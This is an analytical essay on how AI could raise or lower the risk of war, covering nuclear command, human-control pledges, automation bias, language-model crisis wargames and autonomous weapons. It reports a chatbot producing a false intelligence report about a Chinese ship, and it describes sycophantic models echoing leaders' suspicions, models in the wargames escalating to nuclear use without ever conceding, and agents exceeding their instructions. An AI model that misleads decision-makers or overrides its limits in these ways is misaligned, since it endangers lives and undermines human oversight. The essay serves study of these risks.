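AI Frontiers makes a strong case that no government will let a machine decide to launch. An enemy could manipulate the machine's inputs, and there is no data from a nuclear war to train it on. Politics is an even bigger obstacle, because confident politicians would not hand over the most important decision of their lives. An elected leader who proposed it would face public outrage, and an autocrat would be even less willing to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, can order a launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none about nuclear decisions.

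Armed forces also have little need for AI in this role. In conventional war they use it to find moving targets, hit them and check the results, repeatedly, whereas nuclear planners mostly choose large targets in advance. Experiments in which language models start nuclear wars in simulated crises therefore test something that no government has proposed.

This argument is convincing about launch by machine in peacetime, but less so about a government that expects to lose its leaders in the first minutes of a war, which is the situation Perimeter was meant for. Published requests for proposals are also a poor guide to secret nuclear programmes. AI Frontiers goes further and argues that leaders would not blindly follow an AI's advice against their own judgement. That may be true, but their judgement depends on information that AI may already have processed.

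Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, focuses on this problem in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. He worries that AI will give leaders false confidence in what they know. The US Air Force alone has more than 100 separate nuclear command systems, and many conventional sensors and intelligence networks feed into them. A president could keep full authority over a launch without knowing that AI had shaped the information about the enemy, and might not have time to ask during a crisis.

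If a report that casts doubt on an attack had to pass through six stages of automated filtering, each with a 90% chance of keeping it, it would reach the president only 53% of the time. Human staff lose reports too, and AI could lose fewer. But different people tend to make different mistakes, whereas the same model used at every stage might drop the same kind of report each time.

AI has entered some of these systems more quickly than others. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command system. A year later Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), wrote that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries were racing to do so. Scharre and Depp (2026) cover the American side in more detail. Their *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, a reassessment of their 2024 article,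 finds that nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, though some work continues, for example on the cybersecurity of nuclear command. The Pentagon's AI priorities are planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. This eases the worry that machines will launch weapons, but Shanahan expects AI to influence nuclear decisions indirectly, through intelligence analysis.

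### What states have promised

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp call China's agreement a valuable first step and see modest progress since their earlier article. By July 2026, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had made some statement in favour of human control, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. It lists none from Israel or North Korea. The statements vary in wording and scope.

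| Statement | What people are to control | Covers warning and advice? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions | Yes |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| US defence law, fiscal year 2025 | Execution of the president's decisions | No |
| India, February 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons | No |
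| United States, May 2026 | Informing and executing the president's decisions | Yes |
| Russia, 2026 | Human judgement to play a "decisive role" in the nuclear field | Unclear |

The word "informing" matters most in the American wording because it extends the commitment to the warnings leaders receive before they decide. If software had replaced Petrov and passed on the alarm, the Soviet Union would still have kept a promise that covered only the launch decision, because its leaders would have made that decision. Under the broader American wording, one could at least ask whether a person had checked the warning. That wording first appeared in 2022, in the statement with Britain and France and in the Biden administration's nuclear posture review. The Trump administration kept the principle in its May 2026 report.

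Other statements are looser. A Chinese white paper of November 2025 calls for humans to take "ultimate responsibility" and keep weapons under their control. Pakistan supports meaningful human control over nuclear use and urges every nuclear state to endorse it. Russia has objected to putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements because the term has no clear legal definition. The objection has some basis, because SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) finds no shared understanding of that term or of "human in the loop". Under an American definition from 2012, a person is in the loop if a weapon needs an operator to select and authorise its targets. A person who can only stop an automated action is "on the loop".

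None of these statements clearly rules out delegating launch authority to commanders, since commanders are human. They also don't rule out launch on warning. A state could keep its promise and still give an officer only thirty seconds to approve a machine's recommendation.

Most countries want a broader commitment to human control. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to adopt Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems as a whole and urges nuclear states to publish policies to that effect. The United Nations lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the nine opponents. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to RSIS's *Global governance of the AI nuclear nexus*, so no nuclear-armed state voted in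 favour.

Seven of those nine governments have said they support human control, so their votes probably reflect resistance to outside scrutiny more than any plan to automate launch. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that Washington opposed a companion resolution because it might lead to "a global governance regime" for AI, and sees the American vote on nuclear command as consistent with that objection. On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons also called for human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted their conference, according to the Associated Press in *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

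Outsiders cannot verify these promises to keep humans in control. Inspectors would need access to some of a state's most secret software, and the state could change it after they left. Even inside a command centre, they could see that an officer approves each warning but not whether the officer really thinks about it. The promises may still help, because they give officials a reason to object if someone proposes automating a launch, but a rival that fears such a system has little reason to be reassured by them.

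Kimball proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. He also wants states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. Slower retaliation would give leaders more time to discover that an alarm was false, whether or not AI had produced it. Rivals could also see some of the steps involved, such as storing warheads away from their missiles. A state with secure submarines could accept the delay fairly easily, but one that depends on missiles in silos would fear losing them before it could launch them. Horowitz expects states with insecure forces to be less willing even to promise human control.

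## Leaders misled by AI analysis and advice

Shanahan worries that AI will shape what a president knows about a nuclear attack. That worry applies equally to conventional operations, which more people can order and which get less scrutiny. For AI analysis or advice to lead to war, false or slanted output has to reach the people who decide, people under pressure have to miss the error, and the error has to make force look more necessary or more promising than it is.

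AI output reaches military decision-makers in the United States. In late 2024 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all agreed to supply models for American defence work through partner companies (Erskine and Miller, *Computer says, “war”?*, 2026). In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a strategy for an "AI-first" force, with AI supporting everything from campaign planning to strikes. China is at least planning something similar. According to the security company Recorded Future (2025), patent applications show that the Chinese military has designed systems that use generative AI to write intelligence products and process satellite images. One application proposes training a language model on intercepted signals and reports from human sources. The applications do not show that anyone has built these systems.

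Erskine and Miller expect existing AI to contribute directly to decisions about going to war, and call this "imminent and inevitable". They worry that leaders will credit language models with judgement the models do not have, because they write so much like people. A leader might also welcome sharing responsibility for a terrible decision with a machine.

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an analyst at the US military's Special Operations Command Pacific asked an AI chatbot about a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated in the military. American forces prepared to intercept the ship, but just before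 the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered the mistake and called it off.

Lillis and Cohen first reported the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). Other accounts, such as The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), repeat CNN's reporting without independently confirming it. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, not all of whom support every detail. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces the passage that shows which source said what.

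| Detail | Support in CNN's report |
|---|---|
| Forces planned to intercept the ship | Four sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two sources |
| Military aircraft were in the air | Two sources, one of whom also described the boarding party |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |
| What the ship was really carrying | CNN could not find out |

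CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system (Feng, *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, 2026). Neither the Pentagon nor the analyst's command would comment (Raw Story, *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'*, 2026). The main outline of the story is fairly credible because four people described it to experienced reporters, but the claim that the incident nearly started a war is one person's opinion.

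People stopped the operation by checking the underlying intelligence, but no common rule guaranteed that they would. Schuler (2026) explains in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that different parts of the American military use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what the systems produce. The report's familiar format also made the finding look like ordinary intelligence work.

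A boarding would not itself have meant war. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, writes that the episode "could have genuinely led to the extinction of the species", but first the boarding party or the crew would probably have had to kill someone, China would have had to respond with force, and the two governments would have had to fail to contain the fighting. China has responded to worse incidents with furious protests but not force. In 1993 American officials wrongly believed that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and US warships followed it for weeks until a search in a Saudi port found nothing. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which planners had mistaken for a Yugoslav military agency, and killed three Chinese journalists.

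Those mistakes also show that analysts could get Chinese targets badly wrong without a chatbot, but AI could make such mistakes more frequent. If each of the three steps from a mistaken boarding to a war had a one-in-ten chance of following from the one before, one such boarding in a thousand would lead to war. One boarding every ten years would hardly affect the risk. Ten a year would add about one percentage point to the yearly risk of war, more than doubling 80,000 Hours' adjusted estimate of 0.8%. Nobody outside the military knows how often AI errors get as far as this one did, and the public learned of this case only because someone told CNN.

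### Why people miss the errors

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some participants a very reliable but imperfect computer aid in a simulated flight task. These participants missed problems that the aid did not report, and followed its advice when it contradicted both their training and other instruments that were always right. Participants without the aid did better on the monitoring task.

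Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They could change their answer after receiving advice. Some heard that the advice came from a human analyst, and others that it came from an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too readily, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. How much people relied on the advice also depended on the difficulty of the task and their confidence in themselves.

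If soldiers resemble these participants, the risk is greatest just after an organisation gives AI to many people who have a little experience with it. The Pentagon is now in roughly that position, since Raw Story reports that it wants to equip three million personnel with AI tools. But the participants were members of the public looking at aircraft with nothing at stake. Intelligence officers have more training, but also less time and more to fear from ignoring a real threat, so we cannot infer from the experiment how often they would miss an error.

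Automation bias may explain why the analyst believed the chatbot about the Chinese ship. It explains less well why other people believed the report, because the report's format hid AI's role. They seem to have trusted it as they would any report from a colleague, so training them to be sceptical of AI would not have helped much.

The volume of information can have the same effect. The psychologist Paul Slovic and the cyber policy scholar Herbert Lin discussed information overload in an October 2026 *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article, *AI doesn't need "superintelligence" or evil intent to start a nuclear war*. Overload can cancel out an improvement in accuracy. Suppose a headquarters receives 100 reports a day, 4% of them false, and its staff can check them all and catch 90% of the false ones. On average, 0.4 false reports a day get through. AI then raises the number of reports to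 400 and halves the error rate to 2%. The staff can still check only 100, so on average they catch 1.8 of the day's eight false reports and 6.2 get through, about fifteen times as many as before.

Software could check the other 300 and should catch some of the errors. But as with warning sensors, a second check helps much less if it has the same weaknesses as the first. If three analysts ask the same model about a cargo, all three may get the same wrong answer, and a commander would take their agreement as confirmation.

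### Which way the errors push

In a crisis, errors in AI analysis can raise the risk of war even if the AI underestimates threats as often as it overestimates them, because only the overestimates can start a war. In the earlier model, a state strikes first if it thinks an attack is more than 60% likely. Suppose the evidence, properly read, supports an estimate of 30%, and the estimates that reach leaders vary around this figure in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. About 0.6% of estimates will then exceed 60%. If bad AI analysis widens the standard deviation to 15 points, the share rises to 2.3%.

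The model leaves out the extra scrutiny that alarming reports tend to get, which prevented a bad outcome in the case of the Chinese ship. It also assumes that the errors have no overall bias, but language models often lean towards what their user already thinks. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found this tendency in all five AI assistants tested. A leader who suspects an attack and asks for an assessment may therefore receive a more persuasive version of that suspicion. Language models may also favour escalation whoever is asking, and researchers have tried to test this by having them play crisis games.

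### Crisis games played by language models

The best-known early experiment is Rivera and colleagues' *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). Five models that are now several generations old, including GPT-4, played the leaders of fictional countries. All five tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

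Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a more elaborate test with newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear superpowers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and twelve had a deadline written into the scenario.

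On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war and were described to the models in words, without numbers. Occasionally the program simulated an accident by replacing a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that the choice had been replaced. At least one accident happened in 86% of the games.

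The most widely reported figure from the study is that 95% of the games involved nuclear use. In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached or exceeded the level on Payne's scale where tactical nuclear weapons come into play. The exception was a 40-turn game between two copies of GPT-5.2. The figure is a share of games, not of the models' choices. It may also slightly overstate actual use, because one of the options higher up the scale is only a threat of a strategic strike. It is easy to confuse with a separate 95% figure in the study, for games in which both sides made nuclear signals.

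The results for each model are more informative. Each one played 14 sides, counting both sides of its game against itself.

| Model | Reached tactical nuclear use or higher | Reached a strategic nuclear threat or higher | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Of the 42 sides, 32 reached the tactical level. All-out war occurred three times, always in games with a deadline. Gemini chose it once. The other two cases were accidents, where GPT-5.2 made an extreme choice and the program raised it to the top of the scale.

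GPT-5.2 changed the most between open-ended games and games with a deadline. In open-ended games, it reached the tactical level in only one of six attempts and lost to every other model. With a deadline, it reached that level every time and won six of eight games against the others. Payne concludes that a model that seems restrained in one test may be dangerous in another. He cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the scenarios that included them, but his warning is sensible because real crises often have deadlines.

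No model made a concession in roughly 650 choices, although the list of available actions included eight, from a minimal concession to complete surrender. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, in about 7% of choices. Threats did not work well. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

The games' design probably explains some of this. Every game ended with a winner and a loser, so there was little to gain from the kind of settlement that both sides should prefer to war in Fearon's model. In one scenario, the rising power was told that "this opportunity may not come again". Human players also tend to be more aggressive in games than leaders are in real life. Even so, only about 8% of the human teams in Schneider and colleagues' cyberattack wargame used nuclear weapons. That game was far shorter and the situation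 was different, so the gap is suggestive at most.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, describe a game in which AI models ran two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The models could make any move they liked and set their own goals. The countries staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war, and they avoided it again after the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when that side had the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms.

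League and Dawson suggest that the goals in a game, rather than a disposition in the models, may cause escalation. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie instead blame training text, which they think contains much more about coercion and nuclear strategy than about de-escalation. A few runs of each version cannot show which explanation is right, and the Livermore game differed from Payne's in at least two ways. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs of a single model, varying the goals and the choice of moves separately. Repeating the same game would not be enough, because repetition averages out random variation but not a model's consistent biases.

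If goals do turn out to be the cause, that would be only partly reassuring, because military planners usually ask an adviser how to achieve a goal, such as holding an island or breaking a blockade, and rarely ask what their country's goals should be. This is much closer to the Livermore game in which one side had an explicit objective. A planner could also ask the model for ways to end the dispute, but someone would have to think of doing so in the middle of a crisis.

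Comparisons with human players have produced mixed results. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave a US–China crisis scenario to language models and national security experts. By Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Leo Keay's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, reaches a calmer conclusion. Keay ran hundreds of simulations, including a war over Taiwan in 2030. Sides tended to use nuclear weapons when they were about to lose the conventional war in the region, and nuclear use usually stayed limited. Exercises with human players suggested the same threshold.

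That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Keay gave the model a collection of doctrine, historical cases and wargame findings, and required it to weigh escalation against restraint. A model given accounts of what earlier players did may well repeat it. League and Dawson saw an extreme version of this in their Napoleonic games, where France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game.

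These games are better evidence about players than about advisers, because a player's choice takes effect immediately, while an adviser must still persuade someone who will live with the consequences. But the lack of concessions matters for advisers too, because a leader choosing from a list of options that an AI has drafted may not notice that backing down is missing.

### Fabricated evidence

AI can also mislead a government that does not use it, because an opponent or a bystander can use it to forge evidence. India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers, fought for four days in May 2025 after a militant attack in Kashmir. Fabricated images and videos spread widely during the fighting. One AI-generated picture showed a wrecked cricket stadium in Rawalpindi, Pakistan. In an altered video, Pakistan's military spokesman appeared to admit the loss of two aircraft. The investigative group Bellingcat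 traced how the video reached mainstream news outlets. Much of the other false material was made without AI, such as old footage and clips from video games.

The fighting ended in a ceasefire, and there is no public evidence that a fake changed either government's decisions. Governments know how many aircraft they have lost and can check claims about the enemy with radar and satellites. The public can't do this, and an angry public can make it harder for leaders to back down. In the earlier example, a state lost 20 by backing down and 60 by striking first, so backing down was better as long as the chance of being attacked anyway was below 40%. If faked pictures of atrocities increased the political damage and raised the loss from backing down to 40, backing down would be better only if that chance was below 20%.

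Fakes could do more direct harm by getting into intelligence analysis. The chatbot that misidentified the Chinese cargo drew partly on public information. Nobody has suggested that any of it was forged, but a third party that wanted a confrontation could plant false shipping records where a chatbot might use them. Widespread forgery also makes genuine evidence easier to dismiss. If a government released real footage to show that a collision at sea was an accident, its rival could call the footage fake, and might sincerely believe it.

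### When AI analysis corrects leaders' mistakes

AI analysis and advice should be judged by whether it does better than the people and methods it replaces, because leaders also misread their opponents without AI. In October 1950 General Douglas MacArthur told President Truman that there was very little chance of China intervening in Korea. China had already warned, through India's ambassador in Beijing, that it would fight if American troops crossed into the North. Within days of MacArthur's assessment, Chinese soldiers were entering Korea, and the United States and China were at war.

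If it does, the effect could be large. In the bell-curve example, AI that narrowed the standard deviation of estimates from 12 points to 10 would cut the share above the 60% threshold from 0.6% to about 0.13%. Extreme errors are this sensitive to small changes in ordinary accuracy, so a small improvement can prevent most of them and a small decline can multiply them.

Keay argues that AI should be used to explore far more scenarios than a human staff could, so that leaders can see where a plan depends on a fragile assumption. He does not think it should try to predict who will use nuclear weapons or how a war will end. RUSI also warns that refusing to use AI would leave governments relying on a few historical crises and small wargames. This case for using AI is persuasive for peacetime planning, when experts have months to argue about the results, but less so for a crisis, when a leader might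 see a single summary.

There is little public evidence that AI has improved a real warning of war. According to Fortune (2024), the contractor Rhombus Power used generative AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months in advance, with 80% certainty. Even if this is true, one correct forecast cannot show that a system is reliable. A system that gave 80% for every military build-up would also have got this one right, but it would have raised many false alarms. Ruling this out would require seeing all of the system's forecasts, including those for build-ups that did not lead to war. American intelligence agencies also saw the invasion coming months ahead, without needing this forecast.

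Payne's games provide a more systematic test, because the models had to predict their opponent's action every turn. In open-ended games their predictions were quite good. On a scale up to 1,000, Claude's forecasts were off by an average of 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. But predictions could be badly wrong near a deadline. On the last turn of one game, Gemini predicted an all-out conventional effort, on the grounds that GPT-5.2 usually did less than it announced. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large tactical nuclear attack, which an accident then turned into all-out war.

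An adviser with this record would be hard to use well, because leaders would come to trust it over many quiet months and then rely on it most when an opponent's behaviour had just changed. Switching to human experts would not solve this, since they fail in the same way, as MacArthur did. Leaders therefore have reason to keep staff whose job is to argue against the forecast, and to judge an AI system by its record in past crises as well as its average accuracy.

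Accurate AI analysis only helps if leaders believe it. Software might have spotted the Chinese troops who entered Korea in 1950, moving at night and hiding during the day. But American leaders had already dismissed an explicit warning from China as a bluff, and a sycophantic model might have agreed with them.

Some precautions do not depend on how good the models become. Analysts could mark which parts of an intelligence report AI produced and link each claim to the original evidence. Commanders could require a second source that has not passed through the same model before they use force against another great power. A government could adopt both rules without a treaty or inspectors. They would take some time to follow, and an armed force in the middle of a war may be tempted to skip them. But in the case of the Chinese ship, officials managed to check the report after the aircraft had taken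 off and before anyone boarded.

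## Accidents and speed in conventional war

Officials could call off the boarding of the Chinese ship because the boarding party could still receive a new order. An autonomous weapon, which picks or attacks targets without a further human decision, may be out of contact or may already have fired. Writers who worry about such weapons make three separate claims. The first is that autonomous systems may cause an incident that starts a war. The second is that once fighting begins, it may move too fast for political leaders to control. The third is that leaders may be readier to use force if it costs less money and fewer people die.

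### From a malfunction to a war

Suppose an uncrewed American patrol boat in the South China Sea mistakes a Chinese coastguard flare for gunfire and shoots. For this to lead to war, the shots would have to do serious harm. China would have to conclude that they were deliberate, or treat them as deliberate, and respond with force. The United States would then have to strike back.

Automated weapons have already killed people by mistake. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, highly automated American Patriot batteries shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. Nobody retaliated, because the airmen were on the same side as the Patriot crews.

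The later steps from accident to war happen less often. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 American sailors. Iraq called it a mistake, apologised and later paid compensation, and the United States did not strike back. The United States was leaning towards Iraq in the Iran-Iraq War, which made the explanation easier to accept. A year later USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Many Iranians thought this was deliberate, but Iran did not openly retaliate against American forces. The closest case to a malfunction between nuclear rivals came in March 2022, when India accidentally fired a cruise missile that landed more than 100 km inside Pakistan. It killed nobody, and Pakistan only protested, although India took two days to admit the error publicly.

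Accidents are more dangerous when a country is already close to war. The explosion that sank USS Maine in Havana harbour in February 1898 was probably an accident inside the ship. Many Americans, already angry with Spain over Cuba, blamed Spain for it, and the two countries were at war about ten weeks later. During the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers shot down an American aircraft without Moscow's permission. Kennedy did not retaliate, but said the United States should bomb the missile sites if more planes came under fire.

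AI could change these odds in a few ways. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report for the American think tank CNAS, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre point out that human crews can follow an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", which they thought no AI could do. Today's language models can discuss such an order sensibly, but agents built on them still exceed their instructions, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. Software also repeats its mistakes. A flaw in the code of fifty patrol boats could make several of them fire on the same day, whereas a confused pilot fires once. Beijing would find it hard to believe that several attacks at once were an accident.

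### Losing a drone and losing a crew

Escalation seems less likely when an attack destroys an uncrewed machine than when it kills people. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran seven games with 28 people who had military experience. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams were told that the aircraft was a drone, and the other three that it had a crew of four, all of whom had died.

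| What teams did or said | Lost a drone (4 teams) | Lost a crew (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Planned a military operation to recover remains or wreckage | 1, only "if easy" | 2 |
| Wanted to punish the attacker | 0 | 2 |
| Worried that retaliation would escalate | 4 | 2 |

If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams would have chosen strikes anyway, there would be a 1 in 35 chance, or about 3%, that they were exactly the three that lost a crew. A survey of 158 American officers also found that they favoured milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived, so deaths cannot be the whole explanation.

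Real events are also consistent with states responding less forcefully to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. When Iran destroyed a \$130 million American drone in 2019, the United States replied with a cyberattack. *Uncrewed but Confident* (Shugart 2024) recounts how a Russian fighter struck an American drone over the Black Sea in 2023. That incident did not lead to fighting either.

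But if shooting at drones is safer, states will do it more often. Lin-Greenberg found signs of this in a separate game. Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, an account of a talk he gave, describes a "moral hazard" in which leaders send drones where they would not send people. Suppose crewed patrols lead to one shootdown a year, with a 2% chance of leading to serious fighting. If drones lead to ten shootdowns a year, each with a 0.1% chance, the yearly risk halves to about 1%. If the chance is 0.5% instead, the yearly risk rises to about 5%. The games show that the chance per incident falls, but they are far too small to show by how much.

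They also provide little evidence about what would happen if the patrol boat opened fire. If it killed Chinese sailors, Beijing would be in the same position as the teams that lost a crew.

### Flash war

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell to about 9% below its opening level, with more than half of the drop coming in about five minutes, then recovered most of the loss within half an hour. Automated trading programs had reacted to a large sale and then to one another. In a "flash war" between two countries, each side's weapons software would similarly react to the other's moves before any person could step in. CNAS reports that some American writers call fighting at this pace "hyperwar" and that Chinese scholars speak of a battlefield "singularity". Horowitz and Scharre fear that a minor error could then grow into a catastrophe before anyone intervened.

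Comparing automated warfare to automated trading exaggerates the speed of war. A trade takes effect when a computer records it, but a weapon has to reach its target. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest. A missile flying just below the speed of sound crosses it in about seven minutes, a drone at 180 km/h in 43 minutes, and a ship at 30 knots in more than two hours. Ships also run out of missiles. An American destroyer has up to 96 launch cells for its main missiles and normally has to return to port to refill them, so an automated exchange of missiles would soon be slowed by the time ships take to sail back and reload. Commanders also decide beforehand which weapons may fire without human approval. Many navies already allow this for guns and missiles that shoot down incoming missiles, which is far less risky than allowing it for attacks on ships or bases.

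In other respects a flash war would be worse than a flash crash. In 2010 the exchange halted trading in a key futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled some of the most extreme trades. Nobody can pause both sides of a war or reverse its losses afterwards, and a side that pauses alone may lose its ships.

A flash war therefore looks most plausible in cyber operations, in jamming, and among forces already within range of one another, where distance matters least. It would probably begin with a violent hour and then slow down. Leaders would then have time to stop the fighting, but thousands of people might already be dead.

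Governments might also be unable to stop all their weapons. CNAS notes that an autonomous weapon without a communications link cannot receive an order to cease fire, and compares this to the Battle of New Orleans, which armies fought because they had not yet heard that their governments had signed a peace treaty. The harm depends partly on how long the weapon can operate. A drone with six hours of fuel can break a ceasefire for up to six hours, but an underwater vehicle might do so for weeks.

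Competition may push armed forces to accept these risks. Robert Work, then the American deputy defence secretary, asked what the United States should do if a rival's machines made faster decisions, "even if they're bad". The answer may be to automate air defence, but an attack on a fixed base loses very little if people take a few minutes to check it first, because the base will still be there in an hour.

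### Losing fast with nuclear weapons in reserve

A nuclear power that is losing a conventional war may use nuclear weapons to avoid defeat. Johnson (2024), in *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare*, quotes the political scientist Glenn Snyder, who listed "a limited conventional war which one is in danger of losing" among the events that could make it seem more dangerous not to strike first.

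A faster war leaves less time to arrange a ceasefire. A navy that loses 3% of its remaining ships each day will lose half its fleet in about 23 days. At 20% a day, it will take about three. If diplomats have a 10% chance of ending the war on any given day, they have a 91% chance of ending it before half the fleet is gone at the slower rate, but only 27% at the faster one. Heavy early losses may also include satellites and radars that serve nuclear forces, so a leader could be losing the war and the ability to detect a nuclear attack at the same time.

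Quick defeats don't always lead to nuclear use. In September 2022 Russian troops fled much of Ukraine's Kharkiv region within days, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons, although American officials were seriously worried that it might. Russia was losing occupied land to a country without nuclear weapons, and it could still call up more men. A Chinese government that lost an invasion fleet off Taiwan in a week might find it harder to recover, although it too would face American retaliation if it used nuclear weapons. AI could also make such a war less likely if it helped the defender and Beijing saw in advance that its fleet would not survive.

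### Cheap force and the stability–instability paradox

Snyder is better known for the stability–instability paradox, which holds that the more certain two states are that neither can win an all-out nuclear war, the freer they may feel to fight at lower levels. Johnson separates two versions of the paradox. In the "red-line" version, states fight small wars because they trust that nuclear weapons will keep the violence limited. In the "brinkmanship" version, they start small fights knowing that events could get out of control, because that danger puts pressure on the other side to give way. Both versions predict more small conflicts, but only the brinkmanship version predicts that some of them could turn nuclear.

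Johnson argues for the brinkmanship version and thinks AI makes brinkmanship more dangerous by making war faster and more complex and leaving people with less control. Better technology might not help, since leaders could use the extra safety to take bigger risks. He cites Robert Jervis, who wrote that better brakes would not make a game of chicken safer, because the drivers would go faster.

Johnson's evidence is two fictional scenarios in which a crisis over Taiwan leads to an unintended nuclear detonation. He presents them as illustrations, not predictions. They can show that the steps in his argument are consistent with one another, but not how likely those steps are. The evidence for the paradox itself is also weak for such a well-known idea. Johnson cites critics who say that researchers have relied too heavily on two pairs of rivals that fit the theory, the United States and the Soviet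 Union, and India and Pakistan. Causation could even run the other way, with rivals building nuclear weapons because they already fight.

AI can reduce the human and financial losses of war only if machines replace soldiers or expensive equipment. In Ukraine, drones do much of the work that artillery and scouts used to do. With almost no navy left, Ukraine used missiles and uncrewed boats to push Russia's fleet out of the western Black Sea. But neither army can hold a town without infantry, and by June 2025 the British defence ministry estimated that Russia had suffered more than a million killed and wounded.

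AI has replaced less human judgement than one might expect. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026, Air Force Times) reports that automatic targeting finds less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged, and that the Ukrainian drone companies interviewed keep a person in charge of the final strike. It also cites Pentagon figures from 2024, in which the American targeting system Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather, Maven's rate fell below 30%. The software has had two years to improve since then, but camouflage has also improved.

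For great powers, this means that drones make some kinds of force much cheaper than others. Beijing could use them to harass Taiwan's ships or help enforce a blockade without risking many lives. It would still have to land an army to conquer the island, and Taiwan's own drones would make the crossing more dangerous. Drones are therefore more likely to increase the number of small confrontations than to tempt anyone into a planned invasion, and the main danger is that one of these confrontations escalates.

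Leaders may also expect AI to make force less harmful to civilians, and therefore easier to justify politically. But *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi 2026), an investigation of early American use of AI targeting in Somalia for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that the technology had reduced civilian harm.

### The war with Iran

The American air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, was the largest test yet of AI in conventional war. Senior officials cited in Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) said that the Maven system identified priority targets and helped choose the weapons. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Maven, which included Anthropic's model Claude, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, or about one every minute and a half.

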